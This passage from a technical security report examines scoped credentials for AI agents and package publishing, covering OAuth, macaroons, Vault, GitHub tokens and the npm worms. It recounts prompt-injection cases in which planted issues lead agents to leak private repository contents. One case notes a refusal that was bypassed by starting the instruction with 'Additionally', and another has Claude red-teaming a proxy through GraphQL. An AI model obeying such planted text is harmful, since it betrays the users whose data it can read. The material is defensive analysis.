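The authorization server behind an OAuth consent screen issues an access token, and the API that receives the token checks what it permits. Permissions are usually defined as scopes, which have short names such as `billing:write`. The API's designers decide in advance which scopes exist, and an application chooses from them.

Names of this kind suit broad, fixed permissions. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, give two requests that they cannot express well: permission to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant, and permission to read one directory and write one file elsewhere. Their standard adds a field named `authorization_details`, which holds a list of structured objects. If Dana's hosting company defined a type for domain permissions, her script could ask for this:

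```
[{ "type": "hosting_domains",
   "actions": ["add"],
   "identifier": "shop" }]
```

The authorization server must refuse a request with an unknown type or field, so a misspelled restriction produces an error instead of being ignored. An object that lists the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `contacts` and `photos` covers all four combinations, so an application that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate objects.

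Once the user agrees, the permission reaches the API in one of two ways. The authorization server can put the details into a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed document that the API can verify by itself, or the API can send the token to the authorization server and ask what it permits, which the standards call introspection. Either way, the API has to compare the details with the request, just as it would test the restrictions in a macaroon.

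To narrow an existing permission in OAuth, the application has to ask the authorization server for a new token, and the server has to decide whether the new request is within the old grant. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests, because each API gives its fields their own meaning. For example, permission to write includes permission to read in some APIs but may not in others. Macaroons avoid this problem because the server only has to check that every restriction holds.

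Applications also have to find out which types an API understands, but the standard gives them no machine-readable description. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from June, proposes one, along with an error that an API can return when a token lacks the necessary details.

### Revocation, narrowing, size and records

The two OAuth columns below differ because an API that verifies a JWT by itself does not contact the authorization server for each request.

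| | Macaroon | OAuth token looked up by introspection | OAuth token as JWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Issuer deletes the key or blocks the identifier | Authorization server marks the token inactive | Token works until it expires, unless the API checks a revocation list |
| Narrowing | Holder can do it offline | Authorization server has to issue a new token | Authorization server has to issue a new token |
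| Size | Grows with each restriction | Does not depend on the permissions | Grows with the permissions |
| Records | Server sees the restrictions when someone uses the token | Authorization server knows what it granted | Authorization server knows what it granted |

All macaroons derived from the same original share its identifier, so blocking that identifier to stop one agent also stops every other program using a derived macaroon. A third-party caveat that requires a fresh proof from a revocation service makes it possible to revoke one copy separately, but someone has to add the caveat before handing the copy over.

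Narrowing a token offline reduces network traffic. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) presents a macaroon system for groups of agents that delegate subtasks to each other, and compares it with OAuth token exchange, in which each delegation needs a new token from the central server. Narrowing a token was about thirty times faster with macaroons, and the system made about half as many network calls. These savings matter when many agents subdivide a task. A developer who starts one coding agent would hardly notice an extra network call, and would benefit more from being able to narrow a token when the provider's permissions screen offers no suitable option. Even then, the provider's server must be able to recognize and check the restriction.

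A few restrictions rarely take up too much space, but in OAuth a long list of details can make the URL that starts the consent process too long. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend sending such a list directly to the authorization server beforehand.

A macaroon shows all its restrictions but not who added each one, because the signatures depend only on the chain and the text. The issuer doesn't learn that a derived token exists until someone uses it. *AIP (2026)*, a proposal for agent identities, similarly criticizes OAuth because exchanging a token leaves no record of the original chain of authorization, but that isn't always true. In HashiCorp's scheme, described below, the exchange produces a new token that names both the person and the agent.

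### What Fly.io learned from running macaroons

The best evidence from production comes from Fly.io, which rents out virtual machines and, like Railway, offers a GraphQL API. According to Ptacek, Fly.io replaced its OAuth tokens because they were "much too powerful". The new tokens can be restricted by organization, app, machine and storage volume, and for each they can permit reading, writing, creating, deleting or controlling, so a token can allow writing without deletion. The restrictions also include an escape hatch for GraphQL mutations, which suggests that some operations didn't fit the scheme.

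Verification was the hardest part to operate. A server needs the root key to check a macaroon, and with that key it could also issue one for anything. Fly.io did not want all of its thousands of servers to have that power, so it keeps the root keys in a small, isolated service that checks signatures, and lets the other servers test the restrictions. Ptacek (2025) reports in *Operationalizing Macaroons* that servers can answer more than 98% of verification requests from a cache, because a server that has verified one macaroon can verify anything derived from it. The service revokes a token by putting its identifier on a blocklist. Servers poll for changes, and a server that loses contact for too long discards its whole cache. Fly.io therefore cannot check macaroons entirely offline, although holders can narrow them offline. Veski and colleagues' system also sends tokens to a central server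 for verification.

*Vouchsafe (2026)* describes a successor, Biscuit, that removes this difficulty. Biscuit uses public-key signatures, so a server can verify a token without being able to issue one, and it expresses permissions in a small logic language. Veski and colleagues decided against it because its tokens are larger and its cryptography is slower.

Fly.io found macaroons most useful inside its own systems. Its tokens for running programs, for example, are each restricted to one machine, so a thief who copies a token to another computer can't use it there. Tokens bound to a private key, which a later section covers, also protect against this kind of theft. The machine restriction doesn't limit a coding agent that runs on the machine named in the token.

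Customers could also narrow their own tokens, but they made much less use of the design. Ptacek writes that they "don't really take advantage of token features". He gives no figures, but he has little reason to understate the success of a system he promoted. A forum thread, *Example of token attenuation*, shows one obstacle. A user wanted a token that could only list and create certificates, which browsers use to check that a site controls its domain. Crane created his token for a similar job. The user knew which command added a restriction but not how to write the restriction, and put "some-magic-incantation" in its place.

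### Permission by intersection

Instead of relying on one narrow token, a service can set several independent limits and allow only what all of them permit. HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault* does this for Vault, a program that stores secrets and gives them to authorized callers. A request *r* succeeds if

allowed(*r*) = person(*r*) ∧ ceiling(*r*) ∧ session(*r*).

The first term is what the developer may do. The ceiling is the most this agent may do for anyone, and an administrator sets it once. The session term comes from an `authorization_details` list in the agent's token, which names the paths and actions for the current task.

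In HashiCorp's example, an agent reviews proposed code changes for a developer who can read and write both repository tokens and production secrets. The agent's ceiling lets it read repository tokens and nothing else. The tutorial tries four requests:

| Request | Developer | Agent's ceiling | Session grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository token | Allows | Allows | Matches | Allowed |
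| Overwrite the repository token | Allows | Refuses | Matches | Refused |
| Read the production database password | Allows | Refuses | Matches | Refused |
| Read the repository token, with a grant for the production password | Allows | Allows | Does not match | Refused |

In the two middle rows, the session grant is too broad, but the ceiling still blocks the request. A mistake in one limit does damage only if the other two also permit the action. Vault's log records the developer, the agent, the policies that allowed the request and the exact session grant. These details would have resolved several of the open questions about PocketOS.

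The protection depends on the token having the right contents. If it has no `authorization_details`, Vault skips the session check and applies only the other two limits. The ceiling, in turn, applies only to tokens that name an agent acting for a person. The tutorial's local demonstration also signs session tokens with a key kept on the same machine, so an agent that could read this key could write its own session grant. (The features were in a beta version of Vault's paid edition when HashiCorp wrote the tutorial.)

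Permission to read a secret in Vault can still let the agent write elsewhere. Here the secret is a GitHub token, and Vault has no control over what the agent does with it after handing it over. The agent is supposed to post review comments, so the token must allow at least some writing on GitHub, and GitHub's own checks determine how much.

### Too many permissions, and who chooses them

The main practical objection to fine-grained permissions is that they become too numerous to set correctly, so a user in a hurry will grant all of them. A host with twenty kinds of resource and five actions for each has a hundred permissions to offer. A customer who wants to grant them separately for each of thirty projects faces three thousand choices.

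Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that is supposed to issue small refunds but can also refund $10,000 or cancel any subscription, because the only scope available is `billing:write`. A scope named `billing.refund.issue_under_50_usd` would fit, but Auth0, which sells authorization services, warns that writing such limits into names leads to an "inevitable explosion of scopes". It recommends one general permission to issue refunds, with the limit stored as a number. When the agent requests a $75 refund, the server compares 75 with 50 and refuses. This keeps the list of scopes short, but someone still has to enter the limit, and enter another for each agent that needs a different one.

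Software could make some of these choices. Veski and colleagues trained a text encoder to match a user's request with the permissions it needs. On two datasets, it found every necessary permission for about 90% of requests and missed at least one for the rest. It took under 20 milliseconds, which is fast enough to use, and worked with more than 3,100 API operations.

A better reply to the objection is that most people never choose from the full list. They take whatever the creation screen offers first, or copy a setting that worked before, so how broad a token is depends mainly on defaults and templates. Crane's token at Railway and Fly.io's little-used feature for narrowing tokens both fit this pattern, although neither company has published how many of its customers' tokens are broader than their work requires.

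Templates can make it easier to choose a narrow permission. *Securing non-human identities*, by Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, describes how Cloudflare, which manages web traffic and domains, builds a permission from a role and a place where the role applies. For example, a customer can choose the role for managing page rules and apply it to a single domain, without going through individual API operations. However, Cloudflare still supports an older kind of key with full access to the user's account, and templates don't protect customers who use that key.

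Buildkite, the service for building software whose read-only tokens came up earlier, added finer token permissions in late 2026. In *Give agents only the access they need*, "agents" are ordinary programs that run build jobs, not AI systems, but the permission problem is the same. A customer can now create a token that runs jobs and uploads files but cannot read secrets or add steps to the build. Jobs inherit the permissions of the token that registered their agent. A separate setting limits which job queues an agent can join, so a token for routine tests can be barred from release jobs. If a request lacks a permission, the server refuses it and returns an error naming the missing permission.

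Buildkite's enforcement is good, but new tokens default to full permissions and all queues, and existing tokens keep the access they had. Leaving old tokens alone is understandable, since restricting them could break builds that depend on them. There is less reason to give new tokens full access, because no build depends on them yet. Some customers may still have scripts that create tokens without listing permissions, and a narrow default would break those. Buildkite could avoid this by keeping the full-access default for its API and having the web page start with a small template, such as permission to run jobs and upload files.

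Starting with the small template would be fairly painless because the error message names the missing permission. A developer could create a token with that template, run a build, and add the permission named in the first refusal if the job really needs it. A developer who accepts the current default settings gets no refusal, and so has no reason to find out which permissions the job could have done without.

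## GitHub: limiting a token to one repository, and what an agent can still leak

Since 2022 GitHub has offered tokens limited to named resources and operations, with a server that checks both. Railway's customers lacked such tokens in April 2026. These limits work well against an agent that tries to access something outside its task, but less well when the agent is allowed both to read private material and to write where strangers can read. The agent can then leak the private material without exceeding either permission.

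A repository holds a project's files and their history, and can be public or private. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository, or propose changes to its files through a pull request. An agent that helps maintain a public project therefore reads text from strangers, often while using a token that also gives access to its owner's private repositories.

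### A public issue and the private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration that the security company staged with its own demo repositories. The user had a public repository named `pacman`, containing a simple game, and several private ones. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, was connected to the account through GitHub's official MCP server and ran Claude 4 Opus, which was then new. The attack went as follows:

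1. The attacker opened an issue in `pacman`. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, reproduces part of it: the project is amazing but its author is not widely recognized, so the agent should read the README file of all the author's repositories and add a chapter.
2. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues in `pacman`.
3. The agent read the planted issue and followed it into the private repositories.
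4. It opened a pull request in `pacman` that gave the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Anyone could read it.

The agent was a confused deputy, using the user's authority to read the private repositories on the attacker's behalf. GitHub's server could have refused at step 3 if the token had not covered those repositories. An ordinary permission check could not have stopped step 4, because the server received a request from the owner's account to open a pull request in the owner's own repository, and nothing in the request showed where the text had come from.

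Invariant Labs do not say what type of token they used. According to Ganesan, the root cause was one broadly scoped token that covered every repository the user could reach, which is consistent with what the agent was able to read.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user might have noticed that a question about `pacman` had led the agent to a private repository. Invariant Labs point out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

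Invariant Labs calls the problem architectural, since the MCP server's code had no bug, and concludes that GitHub alone cannot solve it with changes on its servers. That goes a little too far, because GitHub's servers can enforce a limit on repositories, although they can't determine which ones the user meant to include. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent's access to the repositories it needs, but says token permissions are often too rigid and proposes its own product, which can refuse any call to a second repository in the same session. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but a developer who moves between ten repositories may well prefer such a rule to ten tokens. The rule applies only to tool calls that pass through the product, so it wouldn't stop an agent that called GitHub from a shell.

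### What each kind of GitHub token can limit

A developer who connects an agent to GitHub can use two kinds of personal access token. Classic tokens have broad scopes. The `repo` scope, for example, gives access to all data in the private repositories that the user can reach, according to GitHub (2022). The same announcement introduced fine-grained tokens, which have more than fifty permissions, each of which the user can set to no access, read, or read and write. One of its examples is a token that can only read issues.

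The third option is a GitHub App, a program with its own identity on GitHub. An owner installs the app on chosen repositories with chosen permissions, and the program then requests short-lived installation tokens. For each token, the program can ask GitHub's server to attenuate its access, limiting it to particular repositories and permissions among those the owner granted to the app.

| | Classic personal token | Fine-grained personal token | App installation token |
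|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All that the user can access | One owner's repositories, or a selection of them, plus read access to everything public | All in the installation, or up to 500 named ones |
| Permissions | Broad scopes | Separate settings for issues, code, pull requests and so on | All that the app has, or a subset |
| Lifetime | Can be unlimited, but GitHub removes tokens unused for a year | The user chooses; can be unlimited unless the organization sets a maximum | One hour |

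GitHub's server checks all three kinds, and a personal token can never do more than its owner.

By default, a token covers every repository in the installation and has all the installation's permissions, so the app must list the repositories and permissions it wants to limit the token to. The token's short lifetime doesn't help if the agent can also read the key the app uses to prove its identity, because the agent could then request another token without the restrictions.

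Fine-grained tokens also have gaps, which GitHub lists in *Managing your personal access tokens*. For example, they can't access several organizations at once or contribute to public repositories where the user is not a member. Open-source volunteers normally aren't members, so a volunteer who wants an agent to contribute with a personal token needs a classic one, which no setting can confine to that project. GitHub says it intends to close these gaps.

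A link can open GitHub's token form with the fields already filled in, which spares users from choosing among dozens of permissions. For example, it can set permission to read a repository's files and an expiry date 45 days away. Someone who publishes a tool for agents could include a link that fills in exactly what the tool needs, and the user would only have to select the repository.

### The same attack with a token for one repository

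The table shows how GitHub's documented rules would apply to the agent's requests if the user in the demonstration had created a fine-grained token for `pacman` alone. It covers two versions of that token, one that can change code and open pull requests and one that can only read issues.

| Request | Classic token with `repo` | `pacman` only, can write | `pacman` only, can read issues |
|---|---|---|---|
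| Read the issues in `pacman` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read a file in a private repository | Allowed | **Refused** | **Refused** |
| Open a pull request in `pacman` | Allowed | Allowed | **Refused** |

With either fine-grained token, the planted issue can still mislead the agent, but the agent cannot read any private repository. The user only asked the agent to look at the issues, so the narrowest token would have been enough. If the user next asked the agent to fix one of the bugs, it would need the middle token. With that token, the attacker could still get the agent to propose bad code, which the maintainer would have to catch in review.

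The token limits only what the agent can read from GitHub. Developers download repositories to work on them, so a coding agent with full disk access can often find copies of the private ones on the laptop. It could copy a file from there into a pull request in `pacman`, and the server would receive only requests to read issues and propose a change, both of which are permitted. The demonstration used a chat application, so it didn't test this case.

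### Public repositories outside the list

GitHub states that fine-grained tokens always include read-only access to all public repositories, even when the token is limited to one repository. This access exposes no private data, but it gives an attacker more places to plant text for the agent to read. A short instruction in an issue can send the agent to a longer one in another public repository, even if a firewall blocks every site except GitHub.

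Writing to public repositories is the greater danger, and it depends on the type of token. GitHub lists as a gap that fine-grained personal tokens cannot contribute to public repositories where the user is not a member, but one developer's test suggests that app tokens can.

*Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* describes Airut, a system Haulos built for assigning coding tasks to Claude by email or Slack. Its app token covered two repositories. All the agent's traffic also had to pass through a proxy, which checked the address of each request against a list of permitted repositories. Haulos had Claude attack this setup every night and report what it found. One night Claude opened an issue in a third repository, `airutorg/website`.

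The proxy missed the request because Claude sent it through GitHub's GraphQL interface, where the target appears only in the request body, which the proxy did not inspect. GitHub's server had access to both the target and the token's limits, but accepted the request anyway. Claude first attributed this to the app's installation, which covered the whole organization. Haulos found that the token was correctly restricted, but that GitHub lets any authenticated user, including an app, create issues in any public repository.

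His test did not show that the token could write to repositories outside the organization where the app was installed, because the third repository belonged to that organization. GitHub's instructions for creating installation tokens say that a token cannot gain access to repositories outside the installation, and do not mention public issues. The narrower result is still damaging, because a developer who limits an agent's token to a private repository would reasonably expect it to be unable to publish anything on the organization's public website project.

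Haulos could not block GraphQL, because GitHub's command-line tool relies on it for routine work such as listing pull requests. Instead, he changed the proxy to read the body of each request and reject any that target a repository outside the list. He also added a list of permitted operations, so an administrator can forbid creating issues altogether. Both repairs are sensible, but he had to rebuild a check outside GitHub that GitHub's own server could make more reliably.

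### Permissions that are safe apart and harmful together

A leak like the one in the Invariant Labs demonstration needs three things, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Two of them concern permissions, and a little notation shows how they combine. Let *R* be everything the agent can read, *W* every place it can write, and *A* everything the attacker can read. An agent that follows the attacker's instructions can leak something if

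*R* ⊄ *A* and *W* ∩ *A* ≠ ∅,

that is, if it can read something the attacker can't, and can write somewhere the attacker can look.

The first condition fails if the token covers only `pacman` and the agent has no other source of private data, because everything in *R* is then public. The second fails if the agent works only on a private repository and can write only there. Haulos's finding means the second condition holds after all, because the agent has one private repository in *R* and a public issue tracker in *W*. Limiting the token to one private repository still reduces the possible loss from all private repositories to one, but that one can still leak, and it may contain the company's most valuable code.

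Neither permission looks excessive by itself. An agent has to read a private repository to fix a bug in it, and GitHub lets everyone open issues in public repositories. A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time could approve both and miss the danger of combining them.

Permission to change code can also be broader than it looks. GitHub Actions automatically runs jobs when something happens in a repository, such as testing each new change. Haulos warns that an agent that can add jobs, or push code that existing jobs run, can run its own code with the repository's secrets and unrestricted network access. That adds the secrets to *R* and the whole internet to *W* without changing the token's permissions. He closed this route in Airut by extending the agent's sandbox to the jobs.

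Many teams run an agent inside these jobs. According to *GitInject* (2026), such an agent typically has a token for the repository, issue and pull-request text from outsiders, a shell, and the ability to post comments that every contributor can see. All three parts of Willison's combination are therefore present even without a mistake in the settings.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub released a product for this purpose, Agentic Workflows, in February 2026. A team describes a recurring task, such as sorting new issues, in ordinary language, and GitHub Actions runs an agent to do it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will abuse legitimate channels.

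The design keeps both secrets and write operations out of the agent's hands. The agent runs in an isolated container behind a firewall. Separate programs hold the keys for the language model and the MCP servers. The agent can read from GitHub, but when it wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it can only submit a proposal to a component called safe outputs. After the agent has finished, other steps examine the proposals:

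- One removes operations that the workflow's author did not permit, or that exceed a set number, for example three pull requests per run.
- Another moderates the content and can strip out web addresses.
- A third removes secrets.

According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, another job checks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code before the system applies any change.

In July 2026 the security company Noma Security published an attack on this product. In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow that ran when an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and body, and replied with a public comment. The workflow could also read other repositories in the organization, including private ones. Levi's team opened an issue in the public repository `poc`, written as a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. After an automation assigned the issue, the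 agent fetched the README files of `poc` and of a private repository, `testlocal`, and posted both in a comment on the issue.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model at first refused the instruction on its own, but complied when the same instruction began with "Additionally", apparently because it took this for a continuation of its task. Levi found the word by repeatedly trying variations, and a real attacker could do the same, since opening another issue is free. This doesn't give a success rate, but it does show that a single refusal offers little protection against someone who can keep trying.

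The workflow's author had permitted comments, so the writing steps had no obvious reason to block the one the agent posted. A README file from a private repository is confidential, but a filter for secrets can pass it because it may contain nothing that looks like a password or key. GitLost was a more serious case of a risk GitHub had described in March, when it wrote that an agent without access to secrets could still do harm, for example through spam or objectionable links.

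The server could have refused the agent's request for the private README. GitHub says a workflow can read other repositories if its author configures a personal access token that covers them. Someone therefore had to extend the agent's access before the attack could work, and Expert Insights reasonably describes the workflow as over-permissioned. Noma set this up in its own repositories, so the demonstration doesn't show how many real organizations have granted the same access.

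GitHub's settings did little to discourage it. The `allowed-repos` setting limits which repositories the agent can read, and GitHub gives its default as "all". GitHub's advice page *Example* recommends the setting to prevent unnecessary reads across repositories, but illustrates it with `myorg/*`, which matches every repository under the owner. In Noma's organization, that would have included `testlocal`. The pattern barely narrows what the workflow's token permits, and GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the setting cannot widen it.

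The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported in July that GitHub had not replied to questions from The Register. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, which GitHub had not added. The note would have taken little work to add and been more useful than another attempt to train the model to refuse.

### Whether separating reading from writing helps

GitLost is a fair test of the idea that an agent is safe if no single credential can both read private data and publish. GitHub's product already separated those permissions, but the README was still leaked.

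Giving the agent two tokens does not change the conditions above. If one token reads *R*₁ and writes *W*₁, and the other reads *R*₂ and writes *W*₂, the agent can read *R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ and write *W*₁ ∪ *W*₂, as if it held one token with all the permissions. GitHub's arrangement is stronger because the agent never holds the write credential. But the later step publishes text that the agent has chosen, so the agent can still leak private text by putting it in an ordinary proposal.

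The separation does prevent other attacks. Ganesan describes a 2026 incident called Comment and Control, in which a crafted pull-request title hijacked several agents running in automated jobs. The agents leaked repository secrets through GitHub itself because those secrets were in their environment. GitHub's design is meant to keep such secrets out of the agent's reach. The design also stops a misled agent from deleting a branch or opening many issues when its author has permitted only one comment. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, keeps the same division between an agent that reads and steps that write.

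To prevent leaks as well, the system has to remove one of the conditions that make them possible. The simplest way is to give the workflow no access to private repositories, which barely limits a workflow that sorts public bug reports. Some teams want the agent to consult private code when it answers public questions, and they would have to give up that feature to get this protection.

Another defense is to keep strangers' text away from the agent. GitHub's integrity filter hides content below a chosen level of trust, and by default it requires approved content in public repositories. A maintainer can approve an outsider's issue by adding a label. In this attack, a maintainer would have had to approve the issue before the agent could read it, but a busy maintainer might have approved a plausible message from a vice president of sales. The filter also makes an agent much less useful to a project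 that wants it to handle reports from the public.

In March, GitHub promised more precise policies that would apply across MCP servers and take account of whether a repository is public or private. Such a policy could block any public comment once the agent had read something from a private repository. It would have blocked GitLost without any check of whether the README was confidential. Enforcing it requires a record of what the agent read earlier in the run, which checking each request in isolation does not provide. The policy would also block harmless comments, such as those written after the agent had read a private file but used nothing from it.

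Some workflows can avoid the problem by publishing less. The example workflow in GitHub Next's article categorizes and labels new issues, which doesn't require writing free text. If the agent must choose one of five labels, its choice can reveal at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per issue. An attacker would need to open roughly 3,400 issues to get a 1,000-character README at eight bits per character, whereas the attacker in Noma's test needed only one issue because the agent had permission to comment.

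## npm: worms that stole publishing tokens, and what the registry changed

Even a token with narrow permissions is easy to copy. In 2025 and 2026 attackers hid malware in JavaScript packages on the npm registry. The malware searched the machines of people who installed the packages and copied thousands of credentials. Some were tokens that could publish other packages, which the attackers could use to reach more machines. GitHub, which runs npm, has since withdrawn the broadest tokens and promoted a way to publish without a stored secret.

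### What the Nx malware collected

Nx is a tool for building software projects, with about six million installs a week. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack, Strumpflohner reports that attackers published malicious versions of Nx on 26 August 2025, which stayed on npm for four hours. A script that ran automatically during installation collected credentials and uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

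The script uploaded the data using GitHub's command-line tool and the victim's stored login, so the upload relied on ambient authority. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the malware uploaded data only from machines where it could use the tool this way.

GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked secrets, found that the malware searched environment variables and the usual file locations for:

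- GitHub and npm tokens,
- SSH private keys,
- API keys for cloud and AI services,
- cryptocurrency wallets,
- login details for AI command-line tools.

GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 public repositories. It calls the repositories "systems" only in its summary, and Ganesan reports them as 1,079 developer machines. One user could have several repositories, because the malware might run more than once. Wiz counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public, and adds that others may have run the malware without any upload. The number of machines is therefore unknown, and 1,079 is probably too low for the number of people affected.

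About half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them. GitHub had quickly deleted most of the repositories, but deleting a public copy of a token does not disable the token. Wiz found almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still valid more than a day after the deletions. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, which left about 5% valid.

The malware also started any AI command-line tools it found, such as Claude and Gemini, and asked them to list files that might contain secrets. GitGuardian identified 366 systems where it tried this, and on 95 of them the tool wrote the list. Wiz analyzed its own sample and found that the attempt succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Some models refused, some tools could not read outside the project's folder, and others searched only the folder that contained Nx. The files the tools listed held fewer than 100 working secrets, while the attack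 as a whole leaked more than 2,000. Ordinary code that searched the usual places found nearly all of them. The refusals did little to protect the files, because the malware ran under the same user account and could read them itself.

On 28 August attackers began using the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 such repositories and Wiz more than 6,700. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 worked, about ten times the number of working secrets the malware had originally collected. Anyone holding a token that can read a repository can also read any credentials left in its files.

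### How one publishing token leads to the next

The attackers published as Nx with a token that the Nx team had stored as a secret for its release job on GitHub Actions, not one taken from a developer's disk. They obtained it through a flaw in another job that handled pull requests from strangers. Because it was a bearer token, npm accepted it from the attackers as it would have from the release job. Nx's real releases carried provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The malicious versions had none, which helped the team recognize them, but npm did not require provenance and developers' machines installed them anyway.

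Shai-Hulud, a worm that GitHub learned of on 14 September 2025, automated this kind of theft. A worm is a program that spreads on its own. According to Akamai, this one stole an npm publishing token, listed every package the token could reach, added itself to each and published the infected versions. Some of the developers who then installed those packages had publishing tokens too. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that the company removed more than 500 infected packages.

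A simple model shows what kept this going. Suppose that *n* machines install one maintainer's infected packages before npm removes them. A share *h* of those machines holds a publishing token from a maintainer the worm has not yet reached, and a share *v* of those tokens works without further proof. The expected number of newly infected maintainers is

*R* = *n* × *h* × *v*.

If 2,000 machines install the packages, one in 500 has such a token and half the tokens work, then *R* = 2 and the number of newly infected maintainers doubles each round. If only a tenth of the tokens work, *R* = 0.4 and the worm dies out. These figures are invented, but a large *v* is realistic. Wiz found that almost 100 of the npm tokens leaked in the Nx attack, more than 40% of the total, were still valid when it published its analysis.

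Limiting each token to one package would reduce *n*, because the worm could infect only that package instead of all the maintainer's packages. But npm would still accept a malicious version of that package, because the token permits publishing it. A correctly scoped token would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, but on npm someone who steals such a token can still publish malware with it.

The worm returned in November and December 2025. SafeDep says the November wave affected more than 25,000 repositories and that the worm later reached PyPI, the Python package registry. A group known as TeamPCP claimed responsibility for a new version in 2026, called Mini Shai-Hulud. Flashpoint counts at least four waves of the group's attacks that year. It found that the malware also installed itself in the configuration of AI coding tools, where it could steal code and secrets during later sessions.

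### The end of classic tokens

GitHub's September 2025 plan allowed only three ways to publish on npm. Developers could publish from their own machines with two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a security key, as well as the login. They could also use granular tokens, which have specific permissions and would expire after seven days, or trusted publishing, which needs no stored token.

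The older classic tokens gave broad access to their owner's account. GitHub stopped issuing them on 5 November, as announced in its *npm security update* (2025), and revoked the rest on 9 December, almost three weeks later than planned. According to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025), a command-line login now lasts two hours, and publishing during that time requires 2FA. A worm or coding agent that finds the stored login therefore cannot publish with it alone.

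The original plan limited granular tokens to seven days, but GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) made seven days the default for new tokens that can publish, and 90 days the maximum. A token stolen at a random point in its life has on average 45 days left under a 90-day limit, compared with three and a half under the original plan. The 90-day limit gets rid of forgotten tokens, but it has little effect on a worm that uses a token soon after finding it.

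New granular tokens that can publish also require 2FA by default. Nobody is present during a build job to complete 2FA, so GitHub let users create tokens that bypass it. Until the summer of 2026, a thief could use one of these tokens to create new tokens or add another maintainer to a package. The token therefore granted much more than permission to publish, and its expiry date offered little protection because the thief could create a replacement first.

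GitHub ended this at the end of July by requiring a person to complete 2FA for such changes (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). Starting in January 2027, it plans to stop tokens that bypass 2FA from publishing directly. They will still be able to read private packages and submit new versions, but a maintainer will have to approve those versions with 2FA.

GitHub also made it harder for malware to run when a package is installed. Version 12 of the npm program, released in July 2026, no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the developer allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Both the Nx malware and Shai-Hulud depended on such scripts. Malicious code can still run later, when the developer uses the package, so the change delays infection and reduces the number of machines infected.

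### Publishing without a stored secret

npm added trusted publishing on 31 July 2025, almost four weeks before the Nx attack. PyPI had offered it since April 2023. Trusted publishing relies on workload identity, where a service recognizes a running program by where it runs and what started it rather than by a stored password or key.

Suppose that Dana maintains a package named `date-tools` and releases it through GitHub Actions:

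1. In the package's settings on npm, Dana enters her GitHub account, the repository `date-tools` and the name of the workflow file that makes releases, `publish.yml`.
2. When a release job runs, it asks GitHub Actions for an identity statement. This is a JSON Web Token, signed by GitHub, that names the repository and workflow the job belongs to.
3. The job sends the statement to npm.
4. npm verifies the signature using GitHub's public keys and compares the contents with Dana's settings.
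5. If they match, npm issues a token that can publish only `date-tools`. Optimism, which publishes packages this way, says the token lasts for minutes.
6. The job publishes the new version and discards the token.

Larson, in guidance for package registries, explains which parts of the identity statement a registry should check, with PyPI as the example. Each check blocks a different kind of misuse:

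| What the registry checks | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| The issuer, here GitHub Actions | Accepting a statement from a service Dana does not use |
| The intended recipient | Reusing a statement that the job requested for another service |
| The repository and workflow | Publishing from another project, or from an unrelated job in the same one |
| The owner's permanent ID number | Taking over an abandoned account name to gain its publishing rights |
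| The expiry time and serial number | Using an old statement again |

Dana's laptop now holds no credential for publishing the package, so malware and coding agents cannot find one there. But an agent with a GitHub token that can change the release workflow or its code could still publish through the release job, and to npm it would look like an ordinary release from the right repository.

The other gap is that npm still accepts ordinary tokens after a maintainer sets up trusted publishing, according to its documentation from September 2025. This gap is easier to miss because GitHub (2025) announced that npm would "only accept publishes from the specific workflow" that the maintainer had authorized. If Dana only sets up trusted publishing, a thief with one of her old tokens can still publish the package. To prevent this, she also has to choose the setting "Require two-factor authentication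 and disallow tokens".

### Complaints from maintainers, and how many have moved

The changes caused a lot of work for maintainers, who are often unpaid. Bahmutov, who has more than 400 packages, describes in *How To Publish To NPM From GitHub Actions* how his automated releases failed after npm revoked his tokens. He rejected publishing by hand and preferred trusted publishing, but at first maintainers had to configure it separately for each package, which philna.sh (2026) called "a huge hassle" for anyone with a lot of them. heise online's *After major attack* reports that the first changes began on 13 October 2025 and that some maintainers received the email about them three days later.

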